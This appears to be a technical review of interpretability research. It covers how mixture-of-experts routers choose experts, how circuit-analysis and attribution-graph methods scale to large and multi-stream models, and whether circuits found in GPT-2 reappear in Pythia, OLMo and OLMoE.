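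One test of whether each expert has a coherent subject used sparse autoencoders on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, the 20 features that add most to its routing margin when the router selects it were described in words, and the descriptions were grouped by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. Twenty random features would fall into about 16.6. The averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so experts have some coherence but are closer to a random collection than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

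Routing depends on many features at once. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, a classifier that saw only one active feature per token predicted the chosen experts with an F1 score of 0.19. With 32 features it reached 0.63, and with 128 it reached 0.73. An older method, which predicts experts from how often each token is routed to each one, scored 0.30.

*RouterInterp* uses a language model to turn this into a description of each expert. For each of the expert's 45 most important features, the model is given texts where the feature is active and the router chose the expert, and texts where the feature is active but the router didn't choose it. The model combines these into one description, which a second model uses to predict routing on new texts. Only 15% of the new texts contain tokens that went to the expert, roughly the natural rate.

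| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| *RouterInterp* | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8, but on an easier test. Half of their examples were positive, so answering "yes" every time would already score 0.67, and the positive examples were those on which the expert wrote most strongly. The two results could both be right if a description is accurate for the tokens on which an expert writes most strongly but leaves out most of the other tokens it handles. The harder test is more relevant to circuit analysis, because a circuit also has to explain the expert's role in ordinary prompts.

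*RouterInterp* is still far from a full account of routing. On gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the texts that its descriptions flag are flagged correctly. Its results also depend on how well the autoencoders reconstruct the stream. In layer 16 of the same model, where reconstruction is worst, features predicted routing less well than raw coordinates of the stream did. The autoencoders read the stream before each layer's attention, but in a sequential block the router reads it afterwards. The features therefore miss whatever that layer's heads add to the stream, which is the signal that flipped the experts in the example above.

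A study of very small models helps to reconcile the claim that neurons in experts are cleaner with the claim that experts are mixed. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained networks to compress 20 artificial features into six dimensions and reconstruct them. A dense network stored ten features, while an MoE network with three two-dimensional experts, only one of which ran at a time, stored eight. Features in different experts could not interfere with each other because the experts never ran together. With more experts, there was less superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The dense networks generally reconstructed their inputs better, but the gap closed as experts were added.

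Lasy and colleagues point out that Chaudhari and colleagues measured how cleanly an expert's weights store features, not which inputs the router sends it. An expert can store all its features cleanly even if they are unrelated. If they are unrelated, single neurons or features within the chosen experts are better units than whole experts, and knowing which experts were chosen mainly shows which neurons and features were available.

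### Do sets of experts specialise?

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick summarise the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 as showing that texts from different domains use markedly different experts. The Mixtral report found little specialisation. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the router relies mainly on the same few experts whatever the topic. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In each model, the top experts for any two domains overlapped by 87% on average. In each layer, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received up to 70% of the total routing weight.

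Wang, Xu and colleagues took the weights at the last token of each prompt unless they specified otherwise, which is a reason for caution about the overlap between subjects. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same words whatever the subject. If these did, much of the overlap would show only that similar final tokens go to similar experts. They also report overlap across domains for question words and function words such as "the", while technical terms spread over many experts. This supports a core for grammar and sentence structure more directly than the overlap between subjects does.

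They also suppressed the committee of a single layer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and renormalised the remaining weights:

| Layer with its committee suppressed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The committees clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show what they do. A model that had lost only its knowledge would still guess about a quarter of the four-option questions correctly. After the intervention in layer 26, about 5% of the answers the model gave were correct, which suggests a broader failure. Wang, Xu and colleagues say they didn't systematically compare these results with suppressing random experts, or experts that the router uses equally often. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that losing any group that contributes so much of a layer's output would do the same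 damage.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a simpler account of both the core and the specialists. Because the router is linear, tokens with similar stream vectors must get similar scores, and they confirmed this in five models. A core of experts could therefore reflect what all the stream vectors have in common. Tokens with very different vectors may still share experts, however. They also found that the experts a model uses while reading a prompt don't predict those it uses while writing the answer. In deeper layers, prompts on unrelated subjects can use nearly identical experts, but the little-used experts matter once the model starts to write. A circuit found on short prompts may therefore not describe the model's behaviour while it generates text.

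### Paths through the layers

Ye and colleagues propose the path as the unit: the sequence of top experts that a token visits in successive layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they followed a colon through 48 layers and found visibly different paths depending on whether it marked a type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. They then recorded paths for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens with identical paths formed coherent groups, such as "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. One group contained brand names and another contained names of substances in food, each in more than one language.

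This coherence comes partly from how strict the criterion is. With 32 experts per layer, nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, so two of 10 million tokens will rarely take the same path unless their vectors are very similar. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured how evenly tokens spread over the paths through all 24 layers of a network with 16 experts per layer. With an ordinary router, the paths of about 7 million tokens had an entropy of 22.2 bits. The maximum for that many tokens is about 22.7 bits, so most tokens had a path almost to themselves. Even so, the paper found that some paths mostly handled punctuation, names of people or verbs such as "said".

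Ye and colleagues ran one test that avoids the strict criterion. They used the same method to cluster tokens by the part of the stream that the router reads and, separately, by the part it can't read. More than 95% of the sampled groups were interpretable in both cases. Groups from the unreadable part mostly repeated a single token, averaging 1.1 different tokens among ten examples, compared with 4.3 for the readable part. This is better evidence that routing follows a token's function rather than its spelling. However, the paths record only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four, and Ye and colleagues didn't intervene on a path to see what depends on it.

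### Topics or combinations?

The claim that each expert has its own topic is the least well supported. In gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues compared how often experts receive tokens from 16 text sources, such as GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed, with each source's share of the text overall. Most experts received most sources at about the overall rate, and only some were strongly skewed toward particular sources. Lasy and colleagues also cite studies in which developers removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its ability to write code, or switched refusals on and off by ablating a few experts. These studies show that certain experts take part in a task, but not that those experts do nothing else.

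There is good evidence that combinations of experts carry more specific information than single experts, but that alone doesn't make a combination a unit of computation. Eight choices from 64 experts identify a token more precisely than one choice does, whether or not the eight experts cooperate. To show cooperation, one would have to remove the experts both individually and together and find that the joint effect differs from the sum of the individual effects, as it does for the three attention heads that join word pieces in Llama 2. Wang, Xu and colleagues removed whole committees of experts but did not remove the experts individually.

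### A theory in which each task has its own expert

An MoE model could in principle send all text on a topic to the same expert. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang et al., 2026) proves this for an artificial language in which a task consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. One task might have the template "… is in …" and the pairs Paris–France and Madrid–Spain. The proof constructs a one-layer model with two attention heads. One head's output depends only on the template and the position in it, and the other's only on the subject, such as "Paris". The router receives only the first output, so it can send every sentence of a task to the same expert, which then looks up the fact.

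The expert needs at most $L\,|T| + N$ neurons, where $L$ is the length of the longest template, $|T|$ is the number of templates for the task, and $N$ is an upper limit on the number of facts in its table. A task with five templates of up to ten tokens and about 200 facts would need at most about 250 neurons, however many other tasks the model performs. In this construction, the circuit for the task consists of the expert and the two heads.

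Training alone didn't produce this solution. Nandakumar and colleagues trained one-layer models on sentences about 50 relations from a database of facts, with five templates and 200 pairs for each. With the ordinary loss, tasks spread diffusely over the experts, and adding a load-balancing loss didn't change this. Tasks aligned clearly with experts only when they added a loss that trained the router to send each task to a designated expert. All three versions reached similar accuracy, so in this setting the model didn't need to specialise by task to perform well, which fits what Lasy and colleagues found in larger models. The theorem shows that such specialisation is possible with one layer and one expert per token, but it doesn't establish how deeper models divide tasks among their experts.

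### Features and attribution graphs

Circuit studies of dense models increasingly connect features in attribution graphs, which show how much each feature influences later features and the output logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds such graphs for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network that approximates the MLP's output through interpretable features, and adds an error term for what the transcoder misses. The method also freezes attention (*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, 2025), as in the 2021 thought experiment.

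Nobody seems to have published attribution graphs for an MoE model. One transcoder could imitate the whole layer, which would keep the graph simple, but a smooth network would then have to approximate a function that jumps wherever the chosen experts change. Alternatively, each expert could have its own transcoder, trained only on the tokens that expert receives, with the routing frozen as attention already is. OLMoE would then need 1,024 transcoders, each trained on an eighth of the tokens on average. The graph would show exactly which experts ran but not why the router chose them.

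A graph could fill that gap with a node for each chosen expert's routing margin. Features and heads would connect to it through the linear formula above, and margins near zero would mark where the graph may fail under intervention. One can measure how often that happens without training transcoders, by ablating heads in gpt-oss-20b on the same prompts, once with the routing frozen and once with it free. If the two results usually agree, frozen-routing graphs are adequate for most prompts. Otherwise, the router has to be part of the circuit.

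## Do circuit methods still work in very wide models?

Routing changes which components are available from one token to the next. Size causes a simpler problem, because a larger model has more components that could belong to a circuit, and so more to search. The circuits themselves need not spread out as models grow, and Venkatesh argues that the type of attention matters more than size.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested circuit methods on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads of 128 dimensions. That implies a residual stream of 64 × 128 = 8,192 dimensions and, at the usual four neurons per dimension, 32,768 neurons in each MLP. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP.

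### Counting and testing connections

Suppose every component connects to every later one, and count a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. A sequential model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads then has this many connections:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big(3H\big[1+l(H+1)\big]+\big[1+l(H+1)+H\big]\Big)+1+L(H+1)$$

The terms inside the sum count inputs to the heads and the MLP, and the terms after it count inputs to the logits. The total is close to $1.5\,(HL)^2$, so it grows with the square of the number of heads.

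| | GPT-2 small | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | 156 | 5,200 |
| Connections between them | 32,491 | 39.7 million |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 2.6 million |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 623 million | 3.4 trillion |

Path patching takes one forward pass per connection for each pair of prompts. At one pass per second, testing every connection on a single pair would take nine hours in GPT-2 small and 15 months in Chinchilla. Each pass through Chinchilla also needs about 600 times as much arithmetic as a pass through GPT-2 small.

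Gradients give an estimate for all the connections at once. Let $z_u$ be the output of the earlier component, $x_v$ the input of the later one, and $M$ the quantity of interest, such as a logit difference. Then

$$\Delta M_{u\to v} \approx \big(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

One run on each prompt gives every $z_u$, and one backward pass gives every gradient. For Chinchilla, the whole calculation, including the dot products, takes about as much compute as ten forward passes, whereas patching takes 40 million forward passes.

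The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it fails where the model's response curves sharply. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 7, so that the first gets 99.9% of the attention. If a patch lowers the first score by 10, its weight falls to 5%. The gradient predicts a drop of less than one percentage point, about a hundred times too small. Gradients are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist of connections to patch, but the shortlist may omit a head that puts nearly all its attention on one token.

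### How crowded is the residual stream?

All these connections share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and as many neurons will read from it later. They expected such a bottleneck to be unusually hard to interpret.

The ratio comes from 25 layers, each with four neurons per dimension, so width cancels out. It is 24 halfway through GPT-2 small and 160 halfway through Chinchilla, because Chinchilla has more layers.

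Signals interfere with each other less in wider models. Two random directions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{model}}}$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small and 0.011 in Chinchilla. If $k$ signals of equal strength are present at one token, a component that reads one of them also picks up noise from the others, of about $\sqrt{k/d_{\text{model}}}$ times the strength of one signal. This ratio stays below 0.3 for up to about 70 signals in GPT-2 small and about 740 in Chinchilla. A wide model can therefore use far more directions than it has dimensions, provided few of them are active together.

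Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some components free up space by reading a signal and writing its negative. Some neurons had nearly opposite input and output vectors, and some heads attended mostly to the current token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in late layers of gated models would fit this role. Such components may delete information only in certain contexts, which would make them part of the computation as well as a way to free up space.

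### Coordinates that stand out

The 2021 rotation argument implies that the stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but some stand out in trained models. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues described "massive activations" in Llama 2 and other models, in which a few fixed coordinates reach values thousands of times larger than the median, usually at the first token or at a punctuation mark or line break. Setting these values to zero ruined the model's performance, while setting them to their average did almost no harm.

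The rotation argument is still mathematically correct, but it shows only that the architecture doesn't favour any coordinate. Training still might. Adam, the usual optimiser, scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah provisionally attributed the special coordinates to Adam.

Large activations disturb circuit analysis mainly through normalisation. If one entry in a 4,096-dimensional stream is 1,000 and the rest are about 1 in size, normalisation makes the rest about 16 times smaller than they would be without the large entry. Zeroing the component that wrote the large value therefore makes every other signal about 16 times stronger at the next layer, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of what information the component carried. Replacing the component's output with its average avoids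 this, since the large value hardly varies. Cosine similarity is also unreliable here, because two stream vectors that share only the large entry have a cosine of 0.996.

### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because only their largest model could answer them in the usual format. On the MMLU benchmark, with five worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla 70B gave the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, and slightly better (32%) when scored on the text of the answers. They therefore couldn't have used a small Chinchilla model to study how a model picks the letter that belongs to a known answer.

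"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" studies how Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions. It starts with logit attribution, which needs only one run per prompt, and averages the results over 128 prompts from six subjects on which the model did well. Of the model's 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct answer's letter. Copying in the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with a different correct answer made the model choose that other answer with most of its usual accuracy.

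Patching the components one at a time gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 of layer 24 had a large total effect because it moves information from the text of the right answer to the final token, where later heads read it through their queries.

Some of those later heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, attend from the final token to the correct letter and copy it into the prediction. Attention patterns were enough to identify them, as with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

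To find out what information these heads use, Lieberum and colleagues compressed the heads' queries and keys from 128 dimensions to three, without any loss of performance on the task. This is less surprising than it sounds, because four labels span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. They guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list" and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the separators or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads use some general information and some that is specific to the letters A to D. With numbers as labels, the model could no longer do the task well, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

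The standard tools thus worked on a model about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but the explanation was only partly right and covers just the end of the circuit. Lieberum and colleagues called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work labour-intensive. The warning about narrow prompts still applies. Heads can behave quite differently on broad data and on a specific dataset, according to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread about HeadVis, a tool for inspecting the heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemma 3.

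### Replacing MLPs with sparse features

Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP, with its tens of thousands of neurons, as one component. Most work on large models since has gone to a finer unit, the sparse feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained replacements for the MLPs of two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the stream $x^\ell$ at each layer $\ell$, activates a few features, and lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

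$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest versions had 10 million features for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

To explain one prediction, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scalars from the actual run and add whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes". The result reproduces the model's output exactly, and everything between two features is linear. The input to feature $t$ is then a sum over earlier nodes,

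$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through OV circuits and the residual stream. This is path expansion for a single prompt, with features in place of heads. The researchers then prune the resulting attribution graph.

For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has parallel paths. One computes the last digit, 5, from numbers ending in 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but ending in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, although the same logic predicts 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

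### How much do the graphs explain?

| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing the MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs without error correction, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

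Two other scores describe individual graphs. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence traceable through features back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Pruning lowers the scores further. In a graph for an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with 55, the default.

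None of these figures shows that the real model computes its answer in the way the graph describes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in the replacement model and in the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the error was already about 0.4 of the effect's variance. The discrepancies grew over further layers. In their case studies, they usually disturbed several features together and chose the layer range that produced the largest effect. This makes confirmation easier to obtain than it would be for a prediction about one feature at one layer.

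The cross-layer design also risks hiding intermediate steps in the computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven similar features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features of the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it misrepresents the computation if the model really does reinforce the signal step by step.

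Another difficulty is that individual features can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They work around this by grouping related features by hand.

On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. When the words of a request to write malware were deliberately garbled, almost every node on the garbled tokens was an error node, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

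Crowding in the residual stream becomes a problem again when one looks for connections that hold for every prompt. The products of feature vectors, which correspond to the virtual weights of the 2021 framework, are often large for pairs of features that are never active together. Weighting each product by how often the two features occur together made the strongest connections easier to interpret. But it also ranked some connections with tiny weights highly, and it would miss connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

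Researchers have since applied the approach to open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes graphs for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which also takes images. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses graphs that keep the features responsible for 80% of the effect on the final logit. These graphs still work with grouped keys, rotary positions and sliding windows because each head keeps its fixed OV matrix.

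### Explaining attention instead of freezing it

Frozen attention is also the method's most serious weakness. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head attended there because "Aunt" came before it, which is the step the 2021 framework explained. Ameisen and colleagues say that in cases like this their graphs are "essentially useless". On a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the earlier "B" without showing why the model attended there.

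Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap with what they call QK attributions. Since a score is bilinear, one can write the destination's stream vector and the source's as sums of feature vectors and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\;\, v_a^T\, W_{QK}\, v_b \;+\; \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

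Here $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at token $i$, and $v_a$ is its vector. In a rotary model, $W_{QK}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. With 235 active features on each side, a single score has about 55,000 terms, so the method depends on a few of them being large. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* also measures how much of each score its low-rank features leave unexplained.

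Explaining a connection also requires knowing which heads it runs through. Between two features ten layers apart, a signal can pass through one head or none in each layer, which gives more than $10^{18}$ routes in a model with 64 heads per layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore placed sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer and each head's contribution to it is easy to compute. However, the steps through the MLPs are then no longer linear, which may make an explanation more specific to one prompt.

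When the model repeats "Sally" after "Aunt", the heads responsible attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Other heads have already passed "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, much as a previous-token head does. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. They had to remove the feature in 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, so other heads had been compensating.

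On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option whose tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. Experiments that moved this feature to a different option supported this explanation. These heads resemble head 18 of layer 24 in Chinchilla, which also attends to the text of the right answer. QK attributions explain individual attention scores but not how the softmax weighs them against each other, so explaining why a head did not attend to the other options still takes manual work.

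### Several residual streams

All these methods assume that each component adds its output to a single stream. Some recent models don't work this way. In hyper-connections, each token has $n$ parallel streams, often four. Collect them in the rows of a matrix $X_l$. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out for DeepSeek's models, layer $l$ computes

$$X_{l+1} = B_l\, X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

where $F_l$ is an attention layer or an MLP. $A_l$ combines the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. GPT-2 is the case where $n = 1$ and all three equal 1.

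Multiplying this out gives a small change to path expansion. What layer $m$ reads from an earlier layer $k$ is the old virtual weight times one number:

$$g_{k\to m} = A_m\, B_{m-1} \cdots B_{k+1}\, C_k$$

In GPT-2, this factor is 1 for every pair of layers. Here it can be close to zero, which disconnects two layers even if their weight matrices match. Suppose there are two streams, layer $k$ writes only to the first, layer $m$ reads only from the second, and each layer between them swaps 10% of the streams' contents. The factor is 0.10 after one such layer and 0.45 after ten. If the layers in between don't mix the streams, it is zero.

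With unrestricted mixing, the product of the $B$ matrices can grow or shrink with depth. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) requires each $B_l$ to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. Products of such matrices have the same property, so mixing alone can't amplify a signal. Other parts of the model still can. *Motif 3* (2026) changed the scale of the write step because repeated amplification was producing activation outliers at large depth.

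The mixing also depends on the input. In *xHC* (2026), a small matrix predicts the mixing weights from the token's current streams. So $g_{k\to m}$ differs from token to token, and removing a component can change how later layers mix everything else. Freezing the mixing matrices restores path expansion for one input, as freezing normalisation does, and the expansion then has a factor for each pair of layers.

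Whether this matters in practice depends on how models use the streams. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that, in small models with four streams, mixing stayed close to the identity after the early layers and most of the signal gathered in one stream, which makes such models nearly single-stream transformers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) notes that these results come from models with 120 and 360 million parameters and may not hold in general.

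Peng, Rai and colleagues (*Ablate and Rescue*, 2026) found that a model with 781 million parameters made more use of several streams. They froze the mixing matrices, set two of the four streams to zero, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappeared. With streams 0 and 1 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. With streams 0 and 2 removed, restoring stream 0 undid 81% and restoring stream 2 undid 75%, which the team interprets as redundancy.

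High recovery doesn't necessarily mean the streams are redundant, however. The measure of damage, KL divergence, grows with the square of a small disturbance. If two streams each supply half of the same signal, restoring one halves the disturbance and removes 75% of the measured damage, even though neither stream duplicates the other. Larger disturbances follow this rule less closely, so we can't tell from the recovery numbers whether the streams are redundant or each supply part of the signal.

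### Layers that choose what to read

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2026, change the stream in another way by letting each layer vary how much it reads from every earlier layer. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), layer $l$ has a learned query vector $q$ and weights the earlier outputs $v_i$ by a softmax over the scores $q \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)$.

The softmax matters less here than in an attention head. The layer normalises the weighted sum before using it, so the softmax's common denominator cancels out. What remains is

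$$\text{input of layer } l \;\propto\; \sum_i e^{\,q\,\cdot\,\text{RMSNorm}(v_i)}\; v_i$$

Each virtual weight thus gains a factor that depends only on the reading layer's query and the source's own output. Setting one earlier layer's output to zero leaves the relative weights of the other sources unchanged, unless those sources were computed from it. But heads in the same layer share a factor, so removing one head can change how strongly later layers read the others.

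Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model, outputs add up within a block of four attention layers and four MoE layers, and later layers select among whole blocks. Ordinary path expansion therefore holds inside a block, while connections between blocks carry the extra factor.

Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that in deep layers the attention weights drift towards uniform, with a maximum of about 0.2. *Depth Memory* describes the standard design as attending to each layer's own output, in which case exactly uniform weights would turn the sum back into an ordinary residual stream. Luo and Cai instead describe it as attending to the accumulated stream after each layer. An early layer's output is then part of every later source, so even uniform weights would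 favour early layers over late ones. An analyst has to check which version a model uses before interpreting its weights.

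## Which circuits found in GPT-2 reappear in Pythia, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen?

Circuit methods can be applied to later models, but they may not find the same circuits there. Another model may do the same task as GPT-2 without sharing any of its internal mechanism. It may also use the same kinds of heads, or even connect them in the same order and so carry out the same algorithm. Heads have to be compared by what they do, not by their numbers, because reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change a model's outputs.

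Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Less comes from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and none of the studies discussed here replicates a GPT-2 circuit in Mistral.

### Induction heads

GPT-2 small has several induction heads. In the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, previous-token heads in earlier layers pass their output to these induction heads, as in the two-layer toy models of 2021.

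Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for such heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The title refers to a measure of how many directions a head's output spans across many inputs. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the head's outputs, collected in a matrix, then

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

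A head that always writes the same vector scores 1, and a head whose output depends strongly on the text scores much higher. In models of this size, though, the measure mostly picked out general-purpose heads in the first two layers. Xu found the induction heads with a simpler test of attention. He built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair "A B", filler, and then "A" again, and selected every head that gave "B" at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were uniform. That is about 20% of the head's attention. He then set the selected heads' outputs to zero. Converted from percentages to counts, the number of sequences for which the model's top prediction was "B" changed as follows:

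| Model | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
| OLMoE | 4 of 256 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

A few induction heads are clearly necessary in Pythia. The results for OLMo and OLMoE are weaker. OLMo got only 20 sequences right before any heads were removed, and in OLMoE, removing random heads did almost three quarters as much damage as removing the induction heads. A check on natural text supports the OLMoE result. At positions where the next word had already appeared, removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

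The starting scores are low because the model has to recognise a single repeated token among hundreds of random ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated a five-token prefix with only eleven tokens in between, and the four larger Pythia models they tested, including Pythia 1B, were at least 92.9% accurate. Xu's scores for Pythia 1B are also unstable. In a repeat of the control with a larger number of heads, removing one random set of heads from the same layers raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other random sets raised it to 8% on average. Some heads evidently suppress the induction prediction, so a change of a few points means little.

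Xu also removed the eight or nine strongest previous-token heads in each model. Accuracy fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.3% in OLMoE. This is what one would expect if these heads supply the induction heads' keys, since all three models use rotary positions, which largely rule out GPT-2's other induction algorithm. However, the control is doubtful because Xu appears to have reused it from the induction experiment. The scores after removing random heads are identical in the two experiments for all three models, although Xu removed more previous-token heads than induction heads, and mostly from other layers.

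In other families, including Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, researchers have found the same kind of head but have not traced where its input comes from. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama 2 7B by Dutta and colleagues, in which the same induction-like heads are used for copying, decision-making and inductive reasoning when the model reasons step by step.

### Indirect object identification

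In GPT-2 small, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and S-inhibition heads pass this on to the queries of name-mover heads. The name-movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Pythia models use this algorithm and keep using it during training. It found circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of training. A gradient-based method scored every connection, and each circuit was the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

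For IOI they went further and checked three steps of the algorithm by path patching. At each step, they measured what share of the total effect came from heads of the expected kind:

| Step | Heads expected to do it | How a head qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | name-mover and copy-suppression heads | copies or suppresses names in a test of its function |
| Direct the name-movers | S-inhibition heads | removing its position signal shifts the name-movers' attention from "Mary" to "John" |
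| Detect the repeated name | induction and duplicate-token heads | above-average score for either attention pattern |

Name-mover and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer, and the shares for the other steps were generally above 50%. The shares stayed steady across training and were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that the Pythia models share an algorithm with GPT-2 small, although unclassified heads could still account for much of the effect. The test for the last step is also lenient, because a head only has to score above average and most heads score close to zero.

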